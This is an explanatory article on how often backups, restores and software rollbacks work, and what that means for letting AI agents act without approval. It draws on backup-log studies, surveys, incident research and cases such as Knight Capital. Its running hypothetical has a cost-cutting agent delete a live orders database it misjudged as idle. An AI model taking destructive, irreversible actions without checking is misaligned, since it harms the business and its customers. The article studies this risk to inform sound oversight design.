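# How reliable are rollback and restore, and how much autonomy can they justify for AI agents?

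## What does it mean to undo an action, and why do agents' permissions depend on it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files or calls an outside service's API, then uses the result to choose its next step. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval first. A common rule, based on reversibility, is that the agent may act alone if someone can easily undo a mistake and must ask if nobody can. How safe this rule is depends on how often undo works in practice.

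Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI agent to cut the cloud bill. The agent finds a database called "orders-old" that looks idle and prepares to delete it, but the database holds the live orders. The agent can delete things without asking because the owner believes a backup job copies every database at midnight.

The agent can do this because it has a tool, here the delete command in the cloud provider's interface, and a credential, the key or token that the provider checks before carrying out a command. The provider makes the same check whether a person or a model sends the command. Agents with this kind of access are now ordinary products. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes models that write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications, and it warns that less human oversight leaves them more room to misread what the user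 wanted. Checking a credential does not prevent such misreadings. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places the risk in sequences of individually permitted steps that together do something no one authorised. The usual protection is an approval point, where the agent must stop and ask a person, but the shop's owner has removed the one that would have applied here.

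### Ways of getting something back

Suppose the agent deletes the database at 6 p.m. The owner's options depend on which kind of undo is available, and people loosely call several different kinds "backup".

A rollback returns software, settings or data to an earlier version. It suits things whose earlier versions are readily available, such as a settings file with a stored history, but is of little use once a database and its history are both gone. A restore rebuilds lost or damaged data from a saved copy. That copy may be a snapshot, which is an image of a disk or database at one moment. Snapshots are often kept on the same system as the original, so they can be lost with it. A replica is a second running copy that receives each change from the original within moments. Replicas protect well against a broken disk but poorly against a mistaken command, because its effects are usually copied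 to the replica too.

Some providers also offer a grace period, during which they only mark a deleted item as deleted and the customer can still restore it. If the shop's provider does this for databases, the owner may be able to recover the database in minutes. Compensation, by contrast, is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund. The shop may well also need to refund customers who paid for orders it can no longer find.

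Even a successful restore has two limits. The recovery point is the moment to which it returns the data, and anything written after that is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes until the service works again. If the shop's last copy dates from midnight, the deletion happens at 6 p.m. and a restore takes four hours, the shop loses 18 hours of data. At 20 orders an hour, that is 360 orders. It also can't take new orders until 10 p.m. at the earliest.

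This assumes somebody notices at once. If the owner finds out at nine the next morning, the shop stays down until 1 p.m., 19 hours after the deletion. The midnight backup job will also have run again with no database to copy, and if it keeps only its latest output, there may be nothing left to restore.

### The argument from reversibility

If an agent asks for approval before every action, each request takes a person's time and attention. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) estimates how often approval rules would interrupt an agent's work, using replays of recorded benchmark runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under a simple rule that separates reading from writing, 652 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task would have stopped for approval at least once. The replay cannot show how people would have answered, but a person who faces that many prompts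 about routine work will probably not read each one carefully.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agent actions into three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions proceed while the operator is notified. The remaining ones are "high-risk or irreversible and require explicit human approval". AWS's reason is that uniform oversight either greatly slows every routine action or lets a consequential one go ahead unchecked. Elsewhere AWS suggests a baseline by which the shop's owner was careless from the start: an agent reads freely, needs one reviewer for low-risk writes, and faces stricter approval for deleting data, moving money or writing to outsiders.

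Government agencies also tie human oversight to reversibility. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants government bodies to enable human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which lists mandatory approval and reversibility after the task as human control points. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance also calls for human approval of actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and for organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency gains. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks, but also to refuse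 actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

The reasoning for tying permissions to reversibility is sound but incomplete. A mistake that someone quickly reverses does little harm, while every question the agent asks takes up someone's time, so it is better to let the agent take reversible actions without asking and occasionally fix a mistake. When an action is irreversible, a single mistake can do more harm than all the questions would.

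But the argument rests on an unstated premise, that the undo will work when someone needs it. Recoverability here means the probability that someone can undo an action's effects in time and at a stated cost. Sorting actions into "reversible" and "irreversible" treats this probability as either one or zero. For the shop it is somewhere in between, and the owner doesn't know where. The owner's figure is assumed, based only on a belief about a midnight job. A tested figure would come from measurement, for instance from restore drills, which are trial restores that check whether the saved copy yields a working system.

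It is easy to assume that an action can be undone without testing it. The AWS page on tiered oversight lists five implementation steps, covering classification, automated filtering, approval requests, timeouts and logging, and none of them tests whether the undo works. Tallam lists rollback as one of six ways a control system can intervene in an agent's work, along with pausing the agent or escalating to a person. Pausing prevents the agent's next action, but rollback has to repair one that has already happened, and whether it can do so depends on the state of another system at the time of the rollback.

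### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if it meets three conditions. First, someone must have recorded the prior state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal, meaning the actor whose authority is in question, must already have the access needed to put the old state back without help from anyone else. Third, the change must not have reached outsiders, whether they only saw it or went on to do something because of it. An audit log, which records who changed what, can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

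The shop does badly on all three. Its midnight copy lacks the day's orders, so the record is incomplete unless the database also kept a running log of changes somewhere that survived the deletion. The agent's credential allows it to delete databases, but not necessarily to create one from a backup. If only the provider's support staff can do that, the shop has to wait for them. And the deletion affected people outside the shop from 6 p.m., when customers began to see error messages. A delivery firm's system may also have found no orders to collect and cancelled the evening van.

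The condition about outsiders is arguably too strict, since almost any change to a public service reaches somebody. Waghmare and Sufi soften it by convention. They treat an action as irreversible if its purpose is to send content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the message. They judge an action that only notifies people as a side effect by whether the underlying change is recoverable. They concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance. A reviewer who counts every possible observer will rate many more actions as irreversible, and it is hard to say that reviewer is wrong.

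The conditions do real work in their suggested policy. Among actions that change anything, an agent may act first and notify afterwards only where all three hold. Where no exact restoration exists but a known further action would make up for the mistake at a bounded cost, the agent should ask, or draw on a budget that someone approved in advance. Harder cases need a person's approval each time, and irreversible actions should never run autonomously. (Several groups have proposed schemes for sorting tools in this way.)

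Meeting the conditions makes recovery possible but not certain. A restore command can fail halfway even when the copy is complete and the person running it has full authority. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command alone doesn't justify autonomy. They also require a verified recovery path and protection for legitimate work that others have done since the mistake.

### Compensation and sagas

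When exact restoration is impossible, compensation is often the best alternative. Computer scientists worked out its logic long before there were AI agents. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) borrowed a rule from bookkeeping. Accountants never alter the books; if they find an error, they annotate it and make a new compensating entry. Gray applied this rule to database transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect as a whole or not at all. Until a transaction commits, making its changes final, the system can cancel it and leave no trace. After that, only another transaction can alter its effects. If a payroll run underpays someone, for example, the remedy is another payment. Gray also described "real" actions, such as the movement of a cash dispenser, which nobody can undo once they have happened.

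Agents' tools tend to commit changes immediately. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with SQLite, a small database program, the tool committed each update before it returned an answer, so a later rollback command could not cancel it. An operator reassured that databases support rollback may be relying on an option that is gone before the agent reports back.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned compensation into a general method. Their problem was the transaction that runs for hours or days and keeps others waiting for the data it has locked. They proposed to break it into a series of smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which commits separately, and to write for each one (the last excepted) a compensating transaction C that reverses it. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole series T1, T2, ..., Tn runs to the end, or it stops after some step j and the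 compensations run in reverse order:

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Garcia-Molina and Salem called such a series a saga. A compensating transaction undoes the transaction it is paired with "from a semantic point of view", but does not necessarily return the database to its former state. Their example is an airline. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one. Three other customers then book, bringing the total to 44, and the saga fails. The compensation must subtract one, giving 43, because restoring the old figure of 40 would erase the other customers' bookings. Compensation can therefore be worse than restoration, because it leaves a trace, or better, because it preserves what other people have done in the meantime.

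Some actions are hard to compensate for. If a letter is already in the post, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter that explains the problem. For a cheque, they suggest sending the bank a stop-payment message, but they offer no suggestion for a transaction that fires a missile.

They also acknowledged the weak point, which is that a compensation is itself a program and can fail. An ordinary database can cancel an unfinished transaction from its own logs, but a saga needs the application's code to have survived the crash, because only that code can work out the reversal. If the compensation has a bug, or looks for a file that no longer exists, the system can neither finish the job nor abandon it. They proposed either writing a second version of the compensation by a different method or having a programmer repair the fault by hand. They called the manual repair inelegant but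 practical.

Sagas are now a standard pattern for systems built from many separate services, and they still have the old weakness. arc42, which publishes reference material on software architecture, lists among the known failures a compensation that keeps failing until the system has to alert an operator, an email or payout that is sent too early and can't be retracted, and a delayed charge that arrives after its refund.

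### The agent's state and the world's state

With an agent, there are two things one might rewind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's epistemic state, which is its context and the information it has gathered, from the state of the outside world. The epistemic state is only data, so an operator can always reset it by cutting the context back to an earlier step. The world can be reset only partly, depending on what the agent has done. The paper calls an action reversible if it has an exact inverse that returns the world to its earlier state. A compensable action has no such inverse, but a further step, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can still lead to an acceptable state. The paper's examples of irreversible actions include settling a payment and deleting unique data that has no backup.

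They therefore argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot make an agent's past actions easier to reverse; only different tools can, such as ones with a cancel function. This follows almost directly from their definitions, so it is more a clarification than a discovery. In their experiments, when instructions changed partway through a task, an agent that went back to the earliest conflicting action wasted far fewer steps than one that started over. The tools were simulations with reversibility labels fixed in advance, so the results don't show how often a real undo succeeds.

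The shop owner might respond to the deletion by resetting the agent to the step before it. The agent's context would then include a database called "orders-old" that no longer exists on the provider's systems. The reset would not bring back the database, and it would remove the agent's own record of what went wrong. Resetting can do further damage when payments are involved, because an agent returned to a point before a transfer has no record of having made it and may well make it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that addresses this problem by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects, which limits what an agent may retry after someone restores it to an earlier checkpoint.

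## How often do backups fail when someone needs them?

The midnight copy will help the shop's owner only if the backup job ran and covered the orders database, the copy is readable, and the restore finishes soon enough to be useful. Backup software logs whether each job ran, but owners usually learn whether the other conditions were met only when they attempt a restore. Data on backup jobs is therefore much easier to find than data on restores.

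### Evidence from backup logs

The largest study of these logs, *Getting Back Up* (Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar, 2016), is now a decade old. It analysed 775 million jobs from more than 20,000 installations of backup software over three years. Most job errors came from misconfiguration, and error rates stayed stable over time and across software versions. Job size and the complexity of the backup policy (the rules for what to copy, when and where) helped predict future errors. The study's abstract gives no error rates for backups or restores.

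Even without a failure rate, the stability suggests that bugs don't cause most errors, since new versions should have fixed some of them. Misconfiguration comes from the people who set up the system, and a new version usually inherits their settings. A finding about causes is therefore likely to stay accurate longer than a failure rate would. However, cloud providers now run the backup jobs for many databases, which leaves customers fewer settings to get wrong.

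*Identifying Trends in Enterprise Data Protection Systems* (Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar, 2015), an earlier paper by the same pair, studied over a million weekly reports from 40,000 systems running NetBackup, a commercial backup product. Misconfiguration was again the main cause, this time of inefficiency. Administrators often left settings at their defaults, and the systems grew in bursts that left some machines unprotected for a while. Job logs miss this gap because a machine that nobody has added to the schedule produces no failed jobs. Suppose the online shop has ten databases, and the midnight job copies nine of them perfectly but leaves out "orders-old", perhaps because somebody judged it by its name just as the agent did. The log will show a success rate of 100%, even though the owner has no copy of that database.

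Later logs show that restores are rare. *HyperProtect*, Qin's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota, breaks down about 600 million jobs from 3,871 backup domains, each a group of machines under one main backup server. Routine backups made up 73% of the jobs and restores 0.9%, or roughly one restore for every 81 backups. An overall error rate therefore barely reflects restore failures. If 2% of all other jobs fail and every restore works, the overall rate is just under 2%. If half of the restores fail, it rises only to 2.4%, a difference that an administrator watching the total could easily miss.

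Qin also examined reports from 2017 and 2018 and found that lack of storage space was always one of the two most common errors. Users tended to allocate space by intuition, poor default values or trial and error. This fits the older finding about misconfiguration. It also means that failures tend to repeat, because a disk that is too full for one backup will probably be too full for the next.

*Intent-driven scheduling of backup jobs* (2025) uses more recent data, from September 2024. It covers schedules for 26,142 machines belonging to hundreds of customers of Veritas, the company then behind NetBackup. It found that 83% of backup jobs used default settings, a habit also seen in the 2015 study. About 3,400 jobs a week failed because the backup window, the hours set aside for copying, had closed. That figure is a count of one kind of error, not a failure rate. If all of those failures occurred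 on the machines in the sample, there was about one a week for every eight machines.

Even if every backup job succeeded, a restore may depend on several backups being readable. Qin describes the usual schedule as a full backup each week and an incremental backup each day, which copies only what has changed since the previous backup. A restore needs the last full backup and every incremental one since, which adds up to seven backups just before the next full one is due. If each has a 99% chance of being readable, independently of the others, all seven are readable 93% of the time (0.99 to the seventh power). At 98% each, this falls to 87%. If one is damaged, the owner can often restore to the backup before it, but the recovery point then moves back by a day or more.

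A restore can also take too long to be useful. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Krebs on Security (2021) reported experts' view that the biggest reason victims with reliable backups still pay is that nobody had tested how long a full restore would take. Fabian Wosar, chief technology officer of the security company Emsisoft, described victims who discover that they need three months to download a couple of petabytes. Downloading two petabytes in 90 days requires about two gigabits a second, so Wosar was already assuming a fast connection. At 100 megabits a second, the shop's four-hour restore would cover about 180 gigabytes. If the database has tripled since that estimate, the restore takes 12 hours at the same speed.

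### Confidence and recovery

Because logs contain so little information about restores, most published figures come from surveys, and companies that sell backup or security products pay for most of those. These surveys usually find that managers trust their backups too much. In Veeam's 2026 survey, 90% of respondents were confident they could recover, but only 28% of the ransomware victims had fully recovered. In a ransomware survey by OpenText, the corresponding figures were 95% and 15%.

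These gaps, of 62 and 80 percentage points, are partly an artefact. Any organisation can say how confident it is, but only victims can say how well they recovered, and they may have had worse defences to begin with. The two questions may also set different standards. A manager who is confident of recovery may mean that the business will be running again, but a company that is running again without a few old files has not fully recovered. These two effects probably don't explain all of such large gaps, particularly as Krebs on Security's experts had seen so many organisations that never tried a full restore.

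Other surveys claim a similar gap on weaker grounds. OpenText's *Overconfident and underprotected* (2025) compares a confidence figure of 97% with the 51% of respondents who had lost data in a cyberattack and the 45% who had lost it through accidental deletion. Foundry's *The confidence paradox*, a white paper based on more than 200 IT and security leaders and quite possibly on the same survey, also reports that 97% were confident, and adds that 83% had a data loss incident in the past year. But a company that restores everything after each incident is right to be confident, even if it has one every month. Foundry's figure for recovery time is more useful. Recoveries took nine hours or more on average, and at 20 orders an hour the shop would miss 180 orders in nine hours.

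### Why the ransomware figures disagree

CrowdStrike and Sophos, two security companies, have also asked ransomware victims about recovery. Their results, together with those from Veeam and OpenText, range from 15% to nearly everyone.

| Survey | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenText | Victim fully recovered | 15% |
| Veeam 2026 | Victim fully recovered | 28% |
| Veeam 2026 | Average share of affected data recovered | 72% |
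| CrowdStrike | Victim could not fully restore | Nearly 40% |
| Sophos 2025 and 2026 | Organisation with encrypted data got data back by some route | Nearly all |

Much of the disagreement is about how much data must be restored to count as a recovery. If, as Veeam reports, 28% of victims recovered everything and the average across all victims was 72%, then the remaining victims recovered about 61% of their data on average. Almost all of them would count as having got data back in Sophos's survey, but none would count as fully recovered in OpenText's.

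Sophos's result is weak evidence about backups because an organisation can recover its data even if its backups were useless, by paying the attacker for a key or finding another copy on an employee's laptop. After a mistaken deletion, paying for a key is usually not an option because no attacker holds the data.

Ransomware attacks also don't show how backups perform under ordinary conditions, because attackers look for backups to destroy. Willie (2026), writing on a Linux website, says that 96% of ransomware attacks target backups and that 76% of those attempts succeed, which would mean that about 73% of all attacks damage them. The article is a weak source for figures this precise, but the tactic makes sense because a victim who can restore has less reason to pay. A faulty disk or a confused agent doesn't target backups in this way, although a single mistake can still destroy a database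 and its backups together.

None of this fully explains why CrowdStrike's figure implies that over 60% of victims restored fully, while OpenText found that 15% did. The two companies may have asked different groups. Asking only organisations that restored from backups leaves out those whose backups were already gone, which raises the success rate.

The sponsors' interests probably affect the headlines more than they affect respondents' answers. A company that sells recovery products benefits from a low recovery figure, and it can get one honestly by asking whether respondents recovered everything. But Sophos also sells security products, and it reported that almost everyone got data back. Checking the exact question each survey asked is safer than discounting every vendor's number by a fixed amount.

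### Where the popular failure rates come from

Articles about backups often repeat that 58% of backups fail. The figure comes from Veeam's 2021 survey of more than 3,000 IT decision-makers, but sources disagree about what it measures. IDM's *58 percent of Data Backups are Failing* applies it to backups, while Security Magazine applies it to recoveries. A footnote in Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Back-Up Arrangements* applies it to "noncloud backups" to support advice to governments, insurers and cloud customers. A failed backup and a failed recovery are different events, so these versions can't all be right.

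The confusion may have arisen because Veeam defined "failure" broadly in its survey. The term included backups that ended with errors or overran their window, and restores that missed their targets. A restore that returned every record but finished an hour late would count as a failure.

Even if 58% of backups did fail, an owner whose latest backup failed could often use an earlier one. The risk of having no usable copy depends on how quickly someone reacts to a failed job, which the 58% figure does not measure. If 58% of nightly jobs failed at random, the chance of three failures in a row would be about 20%, and the chance of seven would be about 2%. Nearly everyone would have a copy from the past week, and a failed job would usually mean only that the owner had to restore an older copy. But failures are not random. When the cause is a full disk or a wrong setting, the job may fail every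 night until somebody fixes it, while the older copies age or expire.

A failure rate of 58% is also hard to reconcile with what well-run companies achieve. Rocket Software's *The Top 5 Reasons Your Backups are Failing* (2019), an ebook for customers, draws on top-performing companies whose backups succeed at least 98% of the time. At that rate, a nightly job would fail at most about once every seven weeks, compared with about four times a week at 58%. Rocket Software picked its companies for their success, so 98% is not typical, and the 58% includes jobs that merely finished late. Most organisations probably have a failure rate between 2% and 58%.

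Two other popular figures are that 57% of backup jobs complete successfully and 61% of restores achieve the desired outcome. Willie credits the first to a 2024 survey of 300 American IT decision-makers by Backblaze, a cloud backup company, but that attribution is unconfirmed. Willie gives no source for the second, and concludes from it that four in ten restores fail when someone needs the data. That conclusion is too strong, because a restore that is slow or slightly incomplete can also miss the desired outcome.

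Backblaze found that 42% of organisations that experienced data loss restored all of their data, according to Disaster Recovery Journal's *2024 state of the backup survey says security incidents and data loss*. The other 58% did not (this figure is unrelated to Veeam's 58%). The sample probably leans towards bad outcomes, because a company that deletes a folder and retrieves it five minutes later may not think of this as data loss. Two other circulating figures, a 31% failure rate and trouble in one recovery out of six, have not been traced to a source. They are not a sound basis for an estimate because it is unclear what they count.

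SecurityInformed reports that backup problems were the leading cause of data loss in a survey by the research firm IDC, responsible for 32% of incidents. Zerto, a recovery company owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, commissioned the survey. The 32% is a share of data losses, but the shop's owner needs to know the share of backups that turn out to have a problem when someone needs them. If a company restored data successfully a hundred times and lost data three times, once because of a bad backup, the first share would be 33% and the second about 1%.

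### Which figures apply to an agent's deletion

The closest evidence for AI agents is a 2021 Veritas survey of 11,500 office workers, because an agent that deletes the wrong database is more like an employee who deletes the wrong file than a criminal. Solutions Review reports that 56% had accidentally deleted files stored in the cloud, and as many as 20% did so more than once a week. When someone discovered the mistake, 20% said the data was no longer recoverable.

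One in five is therefore a reasonable first guess at how often an accidental deletion can't be undone when nobody has tested the undo. The rate per deletion could be much lower, because the survey counted people rather than deletions, and someone who deletes files every week and has lost one for good may well answer "unrecoverable". The rate could also be higher for the shop than for the office workers, because shared drives tend to keep deleted files in a bin for some weeks and a database may not.

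Unnoticed mistakes add further uncertainty. In the same survey, 43% said nobody had noticed their error, and 35% of employees had lied to hide one. If the 43% applies to everyone who deleted something, then 57% of cases came to light, and a fifth of those, or about 11% of all cases, were unrecoverable. If all of the unnoticed losses also became permanent, the unrecoverable share would be 54%. An agent's operator can narrow this range by logging every deletion and checking the log before the grace period ends.

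Veeam's 2021 survey found that 14% of all data had no backup, which gives the owner a rough prior for the chance that "orders-old" was never in the midnight job. That share may be too high for a live orders database, since businesses presumably protect their most important data first, but it may be about right for something labelled old. Foundry's nine hours is a more cautious assumption for recovery time than the owner's four, though it is an average over incidents much larger than one database. The owner can use Backblaze's 42% as a pessimistic check on the chance of getting everything back. The studies of backup logs can't be used to estimate a probability for the deletion itself, but they are a reason to check default settings, storage space and machines missing from the schedule first.

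The estimate should exclude the ransomware figures because they describe attacks on whole networks by people who try to destroy the backups, and the highest figure includes recoveries that did not involve backups. It should also exclude Veeam's 58%, which combines late jobs with lost data and does not account for older copies. The confidence figures have a narrower use. Because 90% or more of managers say they can recover, an owner's confidence barely helps distinguish a good backup from a bad one.

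These numbers are averages over other people's systems, but the shop can test its own. The owner can restore last night's copy into a spare database and check that it contains yesterday's orders. This drill shows whether the job backed up the right database, whether the copy is readable and how long the restore takes. One drill can't show how often restores will fail, but it would catch the most common kind of fault in the logs, an unnoticed wrong setting.

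## How often does rolling back a software change end an outage?

An AI agent can take a shop offline without deleting anything. Suppose it installs a new version of the checkout program, and customers can no longer pay. The obvious fix is to roll back to the previous version, which worked. Large software companies do this often enough that researchers have counted the outages it ended.

Researchers count mitigations, meaning any action that ends or reduces the harm to users, even if the underlying fault remains. After a severe incident, engineers usually write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what they did about it. Researchers then sort the incidents by the action that ended them.

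### What ended severe incidents

In *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues studied 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to a talk on the paper (Satarin, 2023), rollback ended 34 of the incidents (22.4%), more than any other type of action. Infrastructure changes, such as adding capacity or moving traffic, came next with 21.1%. Engineers fixed the code in only 7.9% of cases, although code bugs had caused 27%.

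Rollback is popular partly because it is fast. In the Teams incidents, fixing code or settings by hand took significantly longer. At the software company GitLab, a new fix needed about six hours to pass through the release process, according to an internal plan, *FY22 Q1 Delivery OKR* (2021). The company hoped that rollbacks would cut the average time to mitigate a faulty software change from 5.6 hours to 3.8.

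Rollback also requires less understanding of the fault. In *Generic mitigations*, an article produced jointly by Google and O'Reilly, Mace (2020) calls rollback probably the most common action engineers can take before they fully understand an outage. The shop's owner could therefore roll back the agent's new checkout program without knowing why it fails.

However, rollback can only help if a recent change caused the trouble. Code bugs, wrong settings and deployment errors together caused about 80 of the 152 Teams incidents. If all 34 rollbacks were in this group, they ended about 42% of those incidents. This figure is more relevant than the 22.4% for all incidents to someone whose agent has just changed something, but it is rough. Some of the bugs may have been in the program for years, and some of the rollbacks may have reversed network changes, which belong to another category. Rollback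 ended 47% of the incidents caused by wrong settings, and correcting the setting ended 21%, but there were only about 19 such incidents.

Two later studies looked at AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that rollback ended 15.2% of the severe incidents it examined at Microsoft. More than half of those rollbacks reversed a release of code or libraries, and the rest reversed changes to settings. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) covered 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs language models.

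| What ended the incident | Microsoft Teams | Microsoft's generative AI services | Language-model platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% | No such category |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% | 28.2%, including settings |
| Settings fix | 13.2% | 13.0% | Included above |
| Infrastructure change | 21.1% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Action by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% | No such category |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% | No such category |
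| Recovery without a technical change | 7.9% | 19.7% | 48.1% |
| Deleting a deployment | No such category | No such category | 0.6% |

Incidents on the language-model platform took a median of six to eight hours to mitigate, depending on the month, and in May a quarter took about 49 hours or more. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the slow recovery partly to hotfixes, which are urgent manual changes to code or settings. Some of these hotfixes may have reversed an earlier change, so another researcher might have called them rollbacks.

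*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, examined severe incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Colyer's 2019 summary of the paper, software bugs caused 112 incidents over six months in 2018, and engineers ended 56% of these without patching the code. They rolled back the program, repaired or deleted data, or changed the environment, for example by restarting a process. The study doesn't give a separate figure for rollback, but environment changes were the most common of the three, so rollback can have ended at most about 28% of the incidents.

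The fall from 22.4% to 15.2% is not reliable evidence of a trend. Chen and colleagues also studied Microsoft's other cloud services, where they put the share of improvised fixes at 54.7%, compared with 11.8% in the Teams study. Teams may be unusual, but a gap this large suggests that the researchers also defined their categories differently.

### Why these shares are not success rates

The shop's owner needs to know how often a rollback works when someone tries it, but the studies report the share of incidents that a rollback ended. For Teams, that share would be 22.4% whether engineers tried rollback in 34 incidents and it worked every time, or tried it in 68 and it worked half the time.

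This kind of data can easily omit failed attempts. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded only the first action that worked, so an incident in which a rollback failed and a hotfix succeeded would count as a hotfix. None of the four studies reports how many rollbacks were attempted, and no other known study does. The success rate of rollback is therefore unknown, even for companies whose incidents researchers have examined closely.

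The samples also leave out easy successes. All four studies cover only severe incidents, and a rollback that works within a minute may keep an incident from becoming severe. The Teams study excluded about 35% of incidents because they had no complete postmortem, and engineers may be less inclined to write one for a problem they solved quickly.

An incident that ends with a rollback can still be long. On 19 May 2025, a settings change in Google's Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, began to cause delays and failures. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), monitoring alerted engineers at 9:08 p.m. They started the rollback at 3:29 a.m. and finished it 26 minutes later. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, so the rollback took up about 5% of it. A researcher would probably count this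 as an incident that rollback ended, but a shop that averages 20 orders an hour would have missed about 174 orders if it had been offline for that long.

Most of the delay came before the rollback, while engineers worked out what was wrong. They could have rolled back first and investigated later, as Mace recommends, but only if they had known which change to reverse. An agent that makes dozens of changes in an hour can create the same problem for a small business unless the agent's operator logs the changes.

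### When the old version cannot read the new data

Rolling back a program usually leaves its data unchanged. Suppose the shop's new checkout program works at first but stores delivery addresses in a new format. At noon someone notices that it charges the wrong tax, and the owner rolls it back. The old program starts normally but can't read the addresses in the 60 orders that customers have placed since 9 a.m., so it may crash, skip those orders or misread them. The owner can convert the 60 orders by hand, restore the morning's data and lose them, or reinstall the new version, which charges the wrong tax.

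*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. It excluded bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. In 63% of the failures, the old and new versions handled data in incompatible ways. About 60% of these incompatibilities involved stored data, and the rest involved messages between machines.

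One of their examples is from HDFS, a file system that spreads its files over many machines. The new version could load an index saved by the old version, but it failed to fill in a table that the old format lacked, which caused no visible problem at first. Later the new version saved its own index with the table still empty. When it next tried to load that index, it failed, and all the files were lost. Reinstalling the old program at that stage would not repair the index, so the operator would also need to restore a copy from before the upgrade.

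Zhang and colleagues mostly describe new programs that fail on old data. A rollback needs an old program that can handle new data, which is probably harder because the old program was written before the new format existed, whereas developers writing a new version can look up the old format. In one case from Cassandra, a distributed database, operators upgraded the machines one after another. The machines still running the old version got stuck when they received messages containing a new kind of identifier they could not process, and the whole cluster stopped working.

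These bugs persist in mature software. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates upgrade tests, which found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Six crashed the whole cluster, and four lost or corrupted data. But Han and colleagues note that users and developers of each system report only about one such incompatibility a year on average, so the risk is small for most upgrades, though the damage can be severe. Zhang and colleagues add that some users may solve an upgrade problem by going back to the old version and never report it.

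Developers can avoid much of the risk by splitting a format change into two releases. The shop could first install a version that reads both address formats but still writes the old one, then a week later install one that writes the new format. If the second release goes wrong, a rollback returns the shop to a program that can read every order. This only works if developers plan it before any order is saved in the new format.

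### When the old version has its own fault

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made an outage worse by removing new software that was working correctly, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but this caused no harm as long as nothing activated it.

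In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old code's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A flagged order went to the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server that had only the old code. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.

Flagged orders began to arrive on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it could no longer detect when to stop. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Flagged orders were still coming in, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

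Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that removing the new code "worsened the problem" but did not estimate how much of the loss the removal caused. Even a perfect rollback could only have stopped new trades, because it would not have cancelled those that other firms had already made with Knight.

In effect, Knight rolled back the program but not the flag on its orders. The old code had been harmless the week before, but conditions had since changed. The same can happen in a shop if an agent changes both a program and a setting it reads, and the owner later reverses only one. Recording which changes belong together would help, as would removing unused code.

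Knight could also have caught the problem before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

### When the machines cannot receive the fix

A correction also has to reach the machines that need it. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Han and colleagues estimate that it affected 8.5 million computers and attribute the crash to an inconsistency in data formats. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update, which protected computers that had not yet installed it. But many computers that had installed it crashed at every startup before they could download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

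The time a company needs to withdraw an update hardly depends on how many computers have received it, but repairing computers by hand takes more work with each additional machine. If each of the 8.5 million computers had needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the repairs would have taken more than 2 million hours of work. This total is only an illustration, since the time per machine is assumed and some computers may have recovered without help.

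An agent can lock itself out in much the same way. If it manages a server over the internet and changes a firewall rule in a way that blocks its own connection, it can no longer send the command to reverse the change. Even if the old rule is saved and the agent has permission to restore it, someone with another way into the server has to do so.

### When recovery overloads the system

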